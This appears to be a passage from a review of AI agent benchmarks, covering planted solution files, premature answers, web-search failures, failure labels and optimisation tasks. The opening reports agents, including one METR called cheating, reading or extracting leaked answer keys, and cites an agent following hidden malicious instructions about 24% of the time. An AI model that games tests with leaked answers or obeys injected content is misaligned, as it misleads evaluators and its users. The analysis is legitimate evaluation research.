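An agent might have good reasons to leave an unexplained solution file alone. The file could be an answer key that the testers forgot to remove, and METR treated it as cheating when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave an answer. An unknown script can also do damage. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, cites a 2024 test in which an agent built on GPT-4 followed malicious instructions hidden in outside content about 24% of the time.

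Caution doesn't seem to explain most of these results. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each sighting of the solution, and it found no case in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench, each model didn't mention the solution in at least 96% of the runs where it found the solution but didn't use it. Reading the file counted as using it, so the rate of use includes any agents that opened the file, became suspicious and went no further. The file's name didn't put agents off either. Use on Terminal-Bench was still 37% when the file was called README.md, a name that agents routinely open.

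The evidence is weaker for some of the Terminal-Bench runs. In 45% of the runs where gpt-oss-120b found the solution and left it alone, it mentioned the file and moved on without giving a reason. Models don't write down every reason, so caution could explain some of these runs. In another 5%, it wrote that it preferred its own approach. Still, a careful agent could have read the file without running it and told the user what it found. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that newer models may be much more likely to use an answer they find.

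### Answering while still in doubt

An agent may also notice the evidence but answer before it has enough. Sin, Feng and colleagues measured this in visual tasks with a hidden answer (*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, 2026). In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent lifts one cup at a time and can answer at any point. Before each action it writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4".

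The simulator knows the rules of the task, so it can compute what the agent ought to believe. If θ is a possible hidden answer, p₀(θ) its probability at the start, and o₁, o₂, … the observations after actions a₁, a₂, …, the correct belief before step t is

b(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) · ∏ p(oₛ | θ, a₁, …, aₛ), for all s < t.

This is Kaelbling and colleagues' belief update for a hidden fact that doesn't change during the run. In these tasks, the same actions always give the same observations for a given hidden answer, so each factor is either 1 or 0. The simulator just rules out every answer that contradicts something the agent has seen. If cups 1 and 3 don't hide the red cylinder, cups 2 and 4 each have a one-half probability of hiding it. The researchers counted the evidence as sufficient once the most likely answer reached 95% probability.

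They tested three small open models on three sets of tasks: HiddenGames, which includes the cups; Pro-Worlds, where the agent sees a large picture through a small moving window; and RoboQuest, a set of robot tasks in simulated kitchens. A belief can't be computed for RoboQuest, so they checked whether the agent had seen everything the task required. The prompt told the models to answer only once the evidence settled the matter. Before training, across the nine combinations of model and task set, they still answered on 3 to 68% of the turns when the evidence was insufficient and their own line named several possibilities.

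Ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage this, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-supported answer. Sin and colleagues instead rewarded each action by comparing it with what a teacher with the correct belief would do. With two cups left, the reward was about 0 for lifting either one and about −7.4 for naming one, even if the cylinder was under it. After this training, the models answered against their own stated doubts on only 0.1 to 2.2% of such turns. The table shows averages over the three models.

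| Task set | Answered with enough evidence, before and after training | Correct, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 8%, 51% | 25%, 39% |
| Pro-Worlds | 0.4%, 12% | 17%, 30% |
| RoboQuest | 36%, 74% | 35%, 59% |

The models trained only on HiddenGames, but their accuracy on new kinds of task rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Two standard methods that reward only the final answer lowered accuracy by 1 and 5 points.

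The agent benefited from holding the correct belief rather than from writing the line. When Sin and colleagues rewarded one of the models only for the accuracy of that line, its success rate stayed at about 25% on HiddenGames and fell from 34% to 20% on RoboQuest.

The trained agents mainly kept going for longer than the untrained ones. Each of their steps added about as much evidence as an untrained agent's, and with the same amount of evidence their answers were no more accurate. Taking more steps helps when almost any step reveals something, as with the cups, but not when most steps are useless. In Minesweeper, the trained agents often kept making moves that revealed nothing and never gave an answer.

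Answering despite a stated doubt is also only part of premature commitment. In the cups task and two similar ones, the line stating the untrained models' belief already named a single answer in 38 to 72% of the cases where they answered too early. They acted on that belief but had ruled out possibilities that the evidence still allowed. Asking an agent whether it is sure may not reveal this error, because the agent has no stated doubt to report. When the harness prompted untrained agents to check their evidence before their answers were accepted, accuracy changed by less than 2 points on HiddenGames and Pro-Worlds but rose by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest.

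### Separating finding from using

A web search can fail because the agent never found the right page, or because it found the page and drew the wrong conclusion. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark for telling these two failures apart. It has 200 questions and a modified copy of Wikipedia, in which the agent can discover each fact in a chain only by visiting the page before it.

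In one question, the agent must name the father of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer. With the direct link removed, it has to learn that Kane has a brother, Chad, that Chad's stepmother is Nicole, and that Nicole's husband is Graham Cornes. The agent has to find this route itself, whereas many other benchmarks would state it in the question as "the husband of the stepmother of the brother". The route doesn't prove that Graham is Kane's father, since brothers can have different fathers, so the agent must also be willing to accept a likely answer.

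After each run, Song and colleagues work out whether the agent had enough information. They list the pages it visited and ask the model separately about any missing facts, in case it already knew them. They also give a language model only the evidence the agent had seen and check whether that is enough to answer the question. They can then distinguish an agent that answered wrongly because it failed to use the information it had from one that lacked information and should have said so.

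Across 25 models, agents often had enough information and still got the answer wrong, and they almost never declined to answer when they had too little. Like Engländer and colleagues' planted solutions, this shows that finding information is only part of the task. The test may overstate how often an agent had what it needed, because the hard part may be knowing which question to ask. A model may correctly answer "Who is Kane Cornes's brother?" when asked, yet never think of the brother while looking for the father.

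*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) makes a similar split precise for tasks where an agent can build a tool. Agents face a vault with 9 to 11 locked doors. Examining a door drops the key to a random door and a shard of some type. The agent can keep examining doors until it has every key, or it can discover that two particular types of shard combine into a machine that produces the key to any door. With ten doors, collecting every key takes about 29 examinations on average, because many keys are duplicates, and opening the doors takes ten more actions. The limit is 20% above that total, or 47 actions, so an agent can win without the machine but may run out of actions.

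Let C be the chance that the agent ever holds the right parts, R the chance that it builds the machine if it does, E the chance that it wins if it has built the machine, and G the chance that it wins without building it. Then the success rate is

S = C · R · E + G.

The equation holds exactly, because every winning run either built the machine or didn't, and building it requires the parts. But the terms can't vary independently. Suppose C and E are 90%, R is 30%, and 60% of runs that don't build the machine win anyway. The agent builds it in 27% of runs, so G is 0.6 × 73%, or 44%, and overall success is 68%. If R rises to 100%, only 10% of runs don't build the machine, so G falls to 6% and overall success rises to 87%. Leaving G at 44% would give an impossible success rate of 125%.

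In the experiment, larger models generally gathered the parts more often and made better use of the machine, but they were less likely to build it once they had the parts. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although overall success generally rose with model size. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues call R "recognition", but it also includes the agent's decision. For some numbers of doors and shard types, collecting keys one by one is quicker on average, so not looking for the machine can be sensible. The equation separates the stages at which runs fail, but a low R could mean either that the agent missed the opportunity or that it judged the search not worth the effort.

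### How far the labels agree

The largest set of labels comes from Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected 3,132 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew. Of all the runs, 1,995 failed, and a language model sorted the failures into seven types:

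- missing a change in the environment
- misunderstanding the instructions
- making a false assumption
- planning badly
- ignoring an earlier instruction that is still in view
- building on earlier mistakes
- losing information that no longer fits in memory

Bad planning was the most common label for both models, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Memory limits accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but 2.2% of Claude's, while Claude missed changes in the environment far more often. The paper is inconsistent about which models these were, because the caption of a chart with the same figures names the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

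To check the labels, two experts each sorted the same 40 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61. If pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, a kappa of 0.61 means that the experts agreed on about 73% of the runs and disagreed on about 11 of the 40. The language model agreed with one human annotator more closely, at 0.84. That makes it a good copy of one person's judgement, but when two experts disagree about a quarter of the cases, it doesn't establish the true cause of a failure.

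One example shows why the labels are hard to assign. An agent on a shopping website read that a cancelled order had cost $365.42, moved to another page, and then went back to look for the total again. Wang and colleagues present this as a memory limit. But without checking exactly what was in the model's prompt at that moment, a reader can't rule out that the agent overlooked a number still in view or had a bad plan.

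Results differ more between studies than between annotators. Xu and colleagues found planning failures in 4% of Gemini's failed runs, compared with 46.5 to 64.9% here. The tasks explain part of this difference. OdysseyArena hides the rules, so agents have much to discover. Wang and colleagues' robot tasks give the position of every object and require the whole plan at the start. This leaves little room for other kinds of failure, and 95% of the failures on those tasks were labelled planning failures.

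The choice of labels probably matters too. Wang and colleagues' list has no label for poor exploration. Ordering stock based on an unchecked forecast would probably count as poor exploration in OdysseyArena, but as a false assumption or poor planning under Wang and colleagues' labels.

The same problem appears in Albayaydh and colleagues' review. They collected more than 60 named types of error from 27 papers and sorted them into six groups: faulty tool calls, poor planning under several constraints, decline over long runs, poor coordination between agents, unsafe behaviour and flawed measurement. Poor exploration has no group of its own. For example, they count a trip-planning agent's failure to look up information at the right time as a planning error. They find it somewhat reassuring that lists drawn up independently by different teams overlap, but they matched the categories by their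 own judgement and call the review a narrative synthesis, not a systematic one.

The clearest recurring patterns are behaviours that a reader can see in the records without guessing at their cause. Web agents in the review lost track of their goal and got stuck in loops during long runs, even when the information they needed was still in the prompt. Software agents reread files and repeated tool calls that had already failed. Gemini's repeated invalid actions in OdysseyArena and the loops in Su and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi experiment look much the same. Agents also often invent facts to fill gaps. In one study in the review, models tended to make up missing details of a request instead of asking the user.

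Labelling the same failed runs under both Xu's and Wang's schemes would show how much of their disagreement about planning comes only from terminology. It wouldn't show which failures better information or a better plan would have prevented. To find that out, researchers have to change what the agent receives and run it again, as Shen and colleagues did with paired versions of the same problem.

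## Benchmarks that ask for the best answer under constraints

An agent can follow every instruction and deliver something useful but still fall short because a better answer exists. Benchmarks that test for this require the agent to find the cheapest trip, the lowest spending or the strongest bridge, and compare its answer with the best possible one.

### Feasible and optimal answers

In an optimisation problem, the agent chooses values for the decision variables to make a number, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. Constraints rule out some combinations of values. An answer is feasible if it breaks no constraint, and optimal if it is feasible and no other feasible answer has a better objective value.

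Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 to spend over two weeks. In week 1 it can buy an item that costs 6 and is worth 7. In week 2 it can buy one that costs 9 and is worth 12. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the agent buys the item in that week and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to

maximise 7x₁ + 12x₂, subject to 6x₁ + 9x₂ ≤ 10.

Buying both items costs 15, so that plan is infeasible. The other three plans are feasible and earn 0, 7 and 12. An agent that takes the best offer each week buys the first item, has 4 left and earns 7, while an agent that plans both weeks together waits for the second item and earns 12.

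The first agent's mistake was treating unspent money as worthless, not choosing one week at a time. Let V(m) be the most that an agent can earn in week 2 with m left in the budget, so V(10) = 12 and V(4) = 0. In week 1, buying is worth 7 + V(4) = 7 and waiting is worth 0 + V(10) = 12. An agent that adds V to what each option earns now makes the right choice every week without writing out a whole plan. But V depends on everything that comes later, so it gets harder to work out as the task gets longer.

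An agent that ends with 7 may also have planned well with what it knew. Suppose it can't see the second item in week 1 and thinks the item will appear with probability q. Waiting is then worth 12q on average, so buying the first item is right whenever q is below 7/12 (about 58%). The final score doesn't distinguish an agent that planned badly from one that never learned about the second item.

### Letting a program do the search

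Each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of plans to compare, so 40 choices give about a trillion. An agent with a code tool can write the objective and constraints for a solver instead of searching through the plans by reasoning. A solver is a program that rules out large groups of plans at once and can often prove that no plan is better than the one it found. As with the shop's shelf space, the agent still has to write the constraints correctly.

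Suppose the agent forgets that both weeks share one budget and writes 6x₁ ≤ 10 and 9x₂ ≤ 10 as separate constraints. The solver selects both items and reports a value of 19, but the plan is 5 over budget. If the agent instead never finds the second item, the solver reports 7 and proves that this is the best plan in the model. The solver gives no warning in either case. A missed constraint therefore tends to produce an infeasible answer with too high a value, while a missed option tends to produce a feasible answer that isn't the best.

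### Planning trips from 100,000 hotel offers

Missed options seem to be the bigger problem in travel planning. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai et al., 2025) has agents plan trips to 20 US national parks. GPT-5 plays a user who reveals the requirements during the conversation and wants, for example, the cheapest trip or the one with the most features from a wish list. The agent searches a database of more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers, based on real booking data. Of the 281 tasks, 142 involve only a hotel, 69 add flights, and 70 also add a permit, whose availability limits the hotel and flight dates.

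The researchers worked out every feasible trip in advance, so they could rank the agent's final proposal. The feasibility rate is the share of tasks on which the proposal meets every requirement. The optimality rate is the share on which it is also among the best 5% or 10% of feasible trips. The leading commercial models reached 70 to 90% feasibility but only 20 to 60% optimality, and most models did much worse when a trip included flights or permits.

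The agents were clearly optimising to some extent, since a randomly chosen feasible trip would be in the top 10% only one time in ten. But some of their misses were wide. Over five runs of the whole benchmark, Claude 4 Sonnet's trips were in the top 5% on 34% of tasks, and in the top 20% on only 53%.

Qin and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck is that agents gather too few options. They measured search effort, which is the number of different valid tool calls an agent makes, and search yield, which is the number of different offers those calls return. An agent whose filters exclude nearly everything can have high effort and low yield. Stronger models had more of both. Tool-call errors don't explain these results, since GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude 4.6 models made errors in at most 1.6% of their calls.

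This correlation is suggestive, but stronger models probably also compare options better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 different calls, and when it did, its optimality rate dropped. It may have struggled to handle so much information, or harder tasks may take more searching. When it could write scripts that called the tools, it often made more than 30 different calls and kept a high optimality rate. Overall, scripts raised the share of its trips in the top 10% from 57% to 66%. A script can fetch more offers and also compare them without mistakes, so the gain could come from either or both.

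In one request, the user wants the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone at any time in August 2025. The trip can start on any of 27 days. If each search covers one set of dates, checking them all takes 27 flight searches and 27 hotel searches, which is more than 30 calls can cover. A short script can run these searches in a loop, but an agent making calls one by one has to choose which dates to try.

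GPT-5 sampled early, middle and late August and favoured departures from Tuesday to Friday, on the assumption that these would be cheaper. Midweek trips were cheaper on average in this database. Claude Sonnet 4 tried only 5 and 12 August, gave no reason for choosing them, and picked hotel dates that didn't match the flights. These examples come from one conversation per model, so they illustrate good and bad searching but don't show how common either is.

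Models also did worse when the user took more turns to state all the requirements. When a suspicious user asked the agent to check its answer again without giving new information, no model tested improved significantly.

The simulated user's errors may have caused some failures. Human reviewers found invented facts in about 12 of 198 user messages (6%). The 198 messages came from 45 conversations, so up to about a quarter of the conversations may have contained an invented fact. Such errors would probably lower both rates rather than create the gap between them.

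### Filling orders in a company's database

Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, got almost the opposite result with agents doing office work. Their benchmark, ERP-Bench, has 300 tasks in Odoo, an open-source enterprise resource planning (ERP) program for running a company's sales, stock, purchasing and production. In a typical task, customers have ordered products for certain dates, and the agent decides what to take from stock, what to buy from which supplier and what to make in the factory. The goal is usually to spend as little as possible. Some of the rules are in the instructions, but others are in the database, including company policies in the notes attached to suppliers, customers and products.

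Scoring such work is difficult because the scoring program may not match the instructions. Rana and Ivanov cite an earlier benchmark of airline bookings on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. To avoid this, they write each job as an optimisation problem, solve it, and generate the instructions, database and scoring program from it. An agent that does nothing fails all 300 tasks, while the solver's answer passes all of them. In 16,159 runs, no agent satisfied every rule and also beat the solver's optimum. Such a result would have exposed an error in the model or the scoring.

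Each agent used one of three harnesses. Coding agents wrote commands that read and changed the database directly. Browser agents operated Odoo's web pages through a list of the elements on each page, and computer-use agents worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and several open-weight models, and each agent tried every task five times. The table compares the easiest and hardest groups of tasks.

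| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 50 | 84 |
| Average number of decision variables | 20 | 97 |
| Average number of checks on the result | 56 | 123 |
| Average time for the solver | 0.04 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Pass@5, coding agents | 70.5% | 22.3% |
| Pass@5, browser agents | 46.5% | 7.7% |
| Pass@5, computer-use agents | 56.0% | 9.5% |

Across all three harnesses, agents met every constraint in 25.9% of runs and reached the optimum in 17.4%, so about 9% of runs produced a feasible plan that was not the best. These averages include weaker models and slower ways of working. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once in five runs as a coding agent, at about $5 a task, and 44.3% through the browser, at about $77 a task.

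Feasible plans scored an average of 93.4 out of 100 for optimality. If an optimal plan scores 100, the suboptimal ones averaged about 80, so some of them wasted a fair amount of money. Rana and Ivanov conclude that agents do worse on hard tasks mainly because they break constraints, rather than because they choose poorly among feasible plans. Across the whole benchmark, 74 runs were infeasible and 9 were feasible but suboptimal, which supports this conclusion. These totals are weaker evidence about the hard tasks, because most of the feasible plans probably came from easier ones.

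Hard tasks also have more checks that an agent can fail. If an agent passed each check independently 99% of the time, it would pass all 56 checks on an average easy task 57% of the time, and all 123 on an average hard one 29% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, but a small error rate per check could account for much of the decline. Success fell most clearly with problem size, such as the number of production orders and machines. The number of layers of nested parts made almost no difference, but it barely varied between tasks, so this is weak evidence about the effect of dependency depth.

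A solver needed an average of six seconds to find the best plan even on the hard tasks, so the search itself is not a serious obstacle. A coding agent could also have used a solver, once it had found all the rules and written them down correctly.

### Broken constraints or missed options

Most trips in the travel benchmark met the user's requirements, but many were far from the best. In ERP-Bench, most plans broke a constraint, but two thirds of the plans that met every constraint were optimal.

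The design of the tasks explains some of this contrast. A travel request like the one for Yellowstone has only a few requirements, and some of the simulated users point out when a proposal breaks one, so the agent can correct it. In ERP-Bench nobody points out mistakes, and the agent must also enter its plan as the right kinds of records. A cheap and sensible plan fails if one order is missing. However, a coding agent can read a supplier's price list from the database, while a travel-planning agent sees only the offers its searches return.

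Missing information could still be behind both results. As in the budget example, an agent that misses an option, such as a hotel offer, ends up with a feasible trip that costs too much, while one that misses a constraint, such as a policy in a supplier's notes, places an order that breaks it. ERP-Bench's success rates aren't enough to confirm this, because they don't separate agents that never opened the notes from those that read them and forgot the policy. Putting every rule in the prompt, much as Shen and colleagues do for their simulated businesses, would distinguish the two.

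### Optimising with a robot arm

The travel and office agents could look up the facts they needed, but an agent in the simulated laboratory built by Gao and colleagues has to find them by experiment. In 30 of the 35 tasks, the agent has to measure or predict something, or set up the apparatus to a specification. In the other five, it has to do as well as it can with the equipment, for example by building the strongest possible bridge or by arranging lenses to send as much laser light as possible into an optical fibre.

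The apparatus differs from the textbook in hidden ways, so a textbook design reaches the required standard in only 6% of cases. The agent has to build, test and improve a design. Each trial uses simulated time, and some also destroy material. The table gives the October 2026 results for the three strongest agents.

| Agent | All 35 tasks | 30 other tasks | Five optimisation tasks | Average result on optimisation tasks, as a share of the best known |
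|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 43.3% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.7% | 40.0% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.7% | 28.3% | 10% | 26% |

The other four agents succeeded on at most 8.6% of all tasks and on none of the optimisation tasks.

There are only five optimisation tasks. The percentages fit two runs per task, which would mean Claude succeeded in three of ten optimisation runs and GPT-6 Astra in one. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results therefore don't establish that Claude is better than GPT-6 Astra at these tasks, or that optimisation is harder for Claude than the other experiments.

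They also mostly measure whether agents can set up a design at all, rather than how well they optimise. The seven agents tested at most one design in 80% of the optimisation runs. In 66% of runs, the agent never tested any design of its own because it failed to seat a block, mount a lens or place a weight. In roughly 14%, it tested one design and went no further, which may reflect premature commitment. Some agents did give up early. About half of the failed runs that they ended themselves had more than a third of the budget left.

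Gao and colleagues tested how much physical handling affected success on five of the other experiments. When software carried out every physical operation for the agent, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 20% to 90%, and that of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 0% to 70%. Giving the agents the method and formulas, while still requiring them to operate the arm, did not change their success rates. So on those experiments the agents could mostly decide what to measure but couldn't carry out the measurements.

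The optimisation tasks have no equally clean test. The closest one gave the four weaker agents ready-made skills for grasping and placing objects. Two of them rose from 0 to 10%, probably one success each, and the other two stayed at 0. Either the skills were not reliable enough or these agents also struggle to improve a design once they can build it.

### A visible problem and a running score

On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested. The results differ partly because METR compares models with people, while the travel and office benchmarks compare them with a computed optimum that people might miss too. On OdysseyArena's electricity task, for example, people failed most of the time. The models METR tested are also newer than those tested on the travel and office benchmarks.

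The kind of task probably matters as well. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, used a task with a measurable score. Participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training, run faster. Those working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight. People and models worked together, so the result doesn't show what an agent would achieve alone.

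Someone speeding up a script can read the whole program and time every new version. If a change makes the script slower, they can restore the previous version, so their best result never gets worse. Repeated attempts help only if they can tell which one succeeded, which they can do here by comparing the times.

But a running score can't be the whole explanation. The travel agents could see the price of every offer they found, and JafariRaviz and colleagues' agents learned the exact height of the hidden curve after each query, yet both often settled for a mediocre answer. An agent can use a score to identify its best attempt, but not to find out whether a much better answer lies somewhere it hasn't looked. Code gives more guidance, because the agent can also time each part of a script to see where the remaining time goes.

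ERP-Bench lacks a different kind of feedback. An agent can add up what its plan costs, but it isn't told when the plan breaks a constraint. A plan that breaks one may even look better because it costs less, just as the over-budget plan in the two-week example looks better because it is worth 19. The scoring program could easily catch the error, but it runs only after the agent has finished, so checking the plan is much harder for the agent than for the tester.

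Models may also do well on METR's optimisation tasks partly because they have trained on similar ones, and not only because they can see a score while they work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, which both suit reinforcement learning. Progress did not speed up in the same way on another measure, WeirdML V2, when models worked without external tools, although there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

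If agents are weak on office tasks mainly because they lack practice, the weakness may not last. Rana and Ivanov's software generated all 300 ERP-Bench tasks, each with its own scoring program, in about 11 minutes, so a developer could produce far more for reinforcement learning. Experts would still have to describe each new type of job, which took them about 40 hours for the 29 types in ERP-Bench. The method also covers only work whose rules someone can write down and whose result shows in the database, which excludes negotiating with a supplier or deciding which customer can wait.

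## Experiments that supply the missing piece

An oracle condition, such as the ready-made physical operations in Gao and colleagues' laboratory, measures how much supplying one missing piece helps an agent when everything else stays the same. The gain depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose a task requires an agent to find the facts and then plan well, and it finds the facts 50% of the time and plans well 20% of the time, independently. It succeeds in 10% of runs when it has to find the facts itself and 20% when it is given them, a gain of 10 points. If training then raises its planning success to 90%, those rates become 45% and 90%, so supplying the facts adds 45 points, although the agent is no worse at finding them.

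Help with planning is harder to interpret, because a good plan already reflects the facts. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, built three small games in which a program always knows the best next action and can therefore give exact help. In one game, the agent deletes items from a list by position, working from left to right, and each deletion shifts the positions of the items after it. The program can add a hint for the next step, add the current state of the list, or delete the old history once the state is in view. If h is the agent's history and ⊕ means adding text to it, the agent acts on

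h̃ = prune(h ⊕ plan(h) ⊕ state(h))

instead of h. Even here the pieces overlap, since the program needs the current state to work out the hint. The form of the help matters as well. The models did worse when the worked examples in their prompt didn't match what they saw during the game, so correct information can fail to help just because it arrives in an unfamiliar format.

### One problem in three forms

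In September 2026, Shen and colleagues used this method to separate mathematical ability from acting over time and from finding information. Each of their simulated businesses has at least ten tools, and the main comparison covers five families of problem:

- **Inventory:** order several products over several days, with limited truck space and a fixed charge for each day with an order.
- **Knapsack:** choose which items to stock in each period, with limited shelf space and one budget for the whole run.
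- **Linear programming:** choose amounts that earn the most under linear limits and a shared budget, while the returns change from period to period.
- **Quadratic programming:** do the same with diminishing returns.
- **Routing:** send one vehicle around a set of sites each day, with a daily penalty for any demand that remains unserved.

Each problem comes in the three forms described earlier: the problem is written out, the model acts with the numbers shown, or the model acts with the numbers hidden. The model can run Python code in all three.

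If u is what the agent earns, u₀ what a default policy earns and u* the most that anyone could earn with full information, the score is

(u − u₀) / (u* − u₀),

clipped to between 0 and 1. In these five families, the default policy relies on the forecasts, splits any shared budget evenly across the periods and never makes a query. In the hardware store it earns 22.74, and the best plan earns 45.01. An agent that earns 35 therefore scores 0.55. One that earns 10 scores 0, the same as one that earns 22. An average of 0.2 is therefore not a 20% success rate. It means that the agent gained, on average, about a fifth of what good information and planning could have added.

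The table shows average scores for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, before and after training, with 100 test environments in each family.

| Family | Written out | Acting, numbers shown | Acting, numbers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 0.976 → 0.999 | 0.469 → 0.968 | 0.449 → 0.912 |
| Knapsack | 0.984 → 0.996 | 0.132 → 0.948 | 0.117 → 0.843 |
| Linear programming | 0.978 → 1.000 | 0.161 → 0.732 | 0.143 → 0.661 |
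| Quadratic programming | 0.975 → 1.000 | 0.168 → 0.836 | 0.162 → 0.795 |
| Routing | 0.897 → 0.965 | 0.226 → 0.889 | 0.148 → 0.866 |
| Average | 0.962 → 0.992 | 0.231 → 0.875 | 0.204 → 0.815 |

Before training, the model's score fell by 0.731 when it had to act and by only another 0.027 when it also had to find the numbers. The mathematics was clearly not the obstacle, and neither was randomness, since the same actions always had the same results. With all the numbers in view, the agent could have solved the written-out problem with code on its first turn and then entered the solution period by period, but it mostly failed to do this. The scores alone don't show whether it failed to set up the whole problem, misused the tools or made mistakes while carrying out a good plan.

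Shen and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 2,176 environments, rewarding only the final score. The environments covered inventory, routing and a negotiation game, yet the model improved greatly on the other three families in the table, which it had never practised. Evidently, it could learn most of what it had lacked and apply it to new kinds of problem.

The larger Qwen3.7-Max, without this training, averaged 0.999 on the written-out problems and 0.429 when it had to act and find the numbers. On routing it scored 0.142, no better than the small model before training. Shen and colleagues don't report its scores for acting with the numbers shown, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from acting rather than from finding the numbers.

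### How much hiding the numbers costs

The figure of 0.027 probably understates how much hiding information lowers the score. An agent that scores only 0.231 with all the numbers has little score to lose when they are hidden. Clipping also conceals some of the harm, because a run that already scores 0 can't score any lower, however much more money it wastes. After training, when the agent can use the numbers well, hiding them lowers the score by about 0.060, a third of the remaining gap between the written-out and fully agentic forms.

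After training, the drop in score from hiding the numbers grew from 0.015 to 0.105 in knapsack but shrank from 0.078 to 0.023 in routing. There was only one training run and one round of evaluation, so differences of a few hundredths could be chance. In relative terms, the drop became smaller, since the agent kept 88% of its score without the numbers before training and 93% afterwards. This would make sense if the agent got better at finding the numbers while each one it missed lowered its score more, as in the example where better planning made the same facts more valuable.

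The main conclusion still holds for this model after these corrections. Training improved performance by 0.611 with the numbers hidden and 0.644 with them shown, while showing the numbers improved it by 0.027 before training and 0.060 after. Learning to act therefore helped at least ten times as much as receiving the numbers, whichever came first. Shen and colleagues trained only this model, so whether the same holds for others is an open question.

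u* also assumes full information, which an agent may be unable to get. This matters less where the agent can query everything, and the trained model scored 1 in two of the knapsack runs described below. In facility location, however, the agent can query only 60% of the items, and two scheduling families also limit queries. The model scored 1.000 on all three in written-out form, both before and after training, but when it had to act, training raised its average only from 0.434 to 0.597. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, and measuring how much would require the best possible score under the same query limits.

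The ceiling is harder to reach in the sequential stopping family, where the agent opens sealed options one at a time and can't return to one it has passed. The ceiling, u*, is the value of the best option in the whole sequence, which no strategy can reliably pick. The trained model's 0.767 on this family may therefore be much closer to the best possible result than it looks.

### What the trained model did differently

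Shen and colleagues compare runs by the two versions of the model on the same problem. In one comparison, the agent had a budget of 29 units and eight items to choose from over seven periods. Both versions queried all eight items and used the code tool. The untrained model looked for the best combination in each period separately, spent 27 of the 29 units in the first three periods and scored 0. The trained model planned all seven periods together before buying anything and scored 1. The untrained model had every fact it needed, so its failure was due entirely to poor planning.

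In another run, the untrained model wrote that it needed to query the items to learn their true profits, but it queried only four of the eight before it started buying. By the time it identified an item that would be very valuable later on, it had 4 units left and couldn't afford it. The trained model queried all eight first and again scored 1.

In the third example, the untrained model made the opposite mistake and gathered too much information. The agent could inspect any of 14 candidates, each at a price, and then had to choose one. After two cheap inspections, the untrained model had found a candidate worth 93.29, but it inspected all the others before choosing it. The inspections cost 134 in total, leaving a loss of 40.71. The trained model stopped after eight inspections that cost 27, chose the same candidate and kept 66.29. So training didn't simply make the model gather more information.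 These examples were hand-picked and don't show how common each mistake was.

The trained model also ran code more often, in 79% of runs, up from 50% before training. Shen and colleagues estimate that this increase accounts for only 0.030 of an average gain of 0.443 across eight families. The rest came from better results both in runs that used code and in runs that didn't.

To see what happens as problems grow, they trained a separate copy of the model on each of four sizes of knapsack problem.

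| Size | Before training | After training at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 items, 5 periods | 0.432 | 0.843 |
| 8 items, 7 periods | 0.321 | 0.872 |
| 9 items, 9 periods | 0.237 | 0.912 |
| 11 items, 11 periods | 0.085 | 0.946 |

The untrained model's score fell by four fifths as the problems grew, while the trained copies did slightly better on the larger ones. The decline therefore wasn't a fixed limit of a model this small. Larger problems may not have become easier for the trained copies, though. The default policy splits the budget evenly, which may waste more over a longer run, and an equally good plan would then score higher. Items and periods also increased together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them hurt the untrained model. Nor does it show that practice on small problems prepares a model for large ones, because each copy practised on problems the same size as those in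 its test.

### Does the practice carry over?

Shen and colleagues next tested the model on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on. As a control, they gave another copy of the same model an equal amount of training on EnvScaler, an existing collection of simulated tool-use tasks in which an agent earns a reward for each checklist item it completes.

| Benchmark | Before training | EnvScaler training | Shen and colleagues' training |
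|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, average of ten tests | 61.25 | 58.56 | 64.08 |
| Travel planning, plan score | 0.700 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| Online shop, average final balance | 54,294 | 52,661 | 182,844 |

The control matters because any practice with tools might have helped. EnvScaler training helped with travel but not with the other two, so the kind of practice seems to make a difference.

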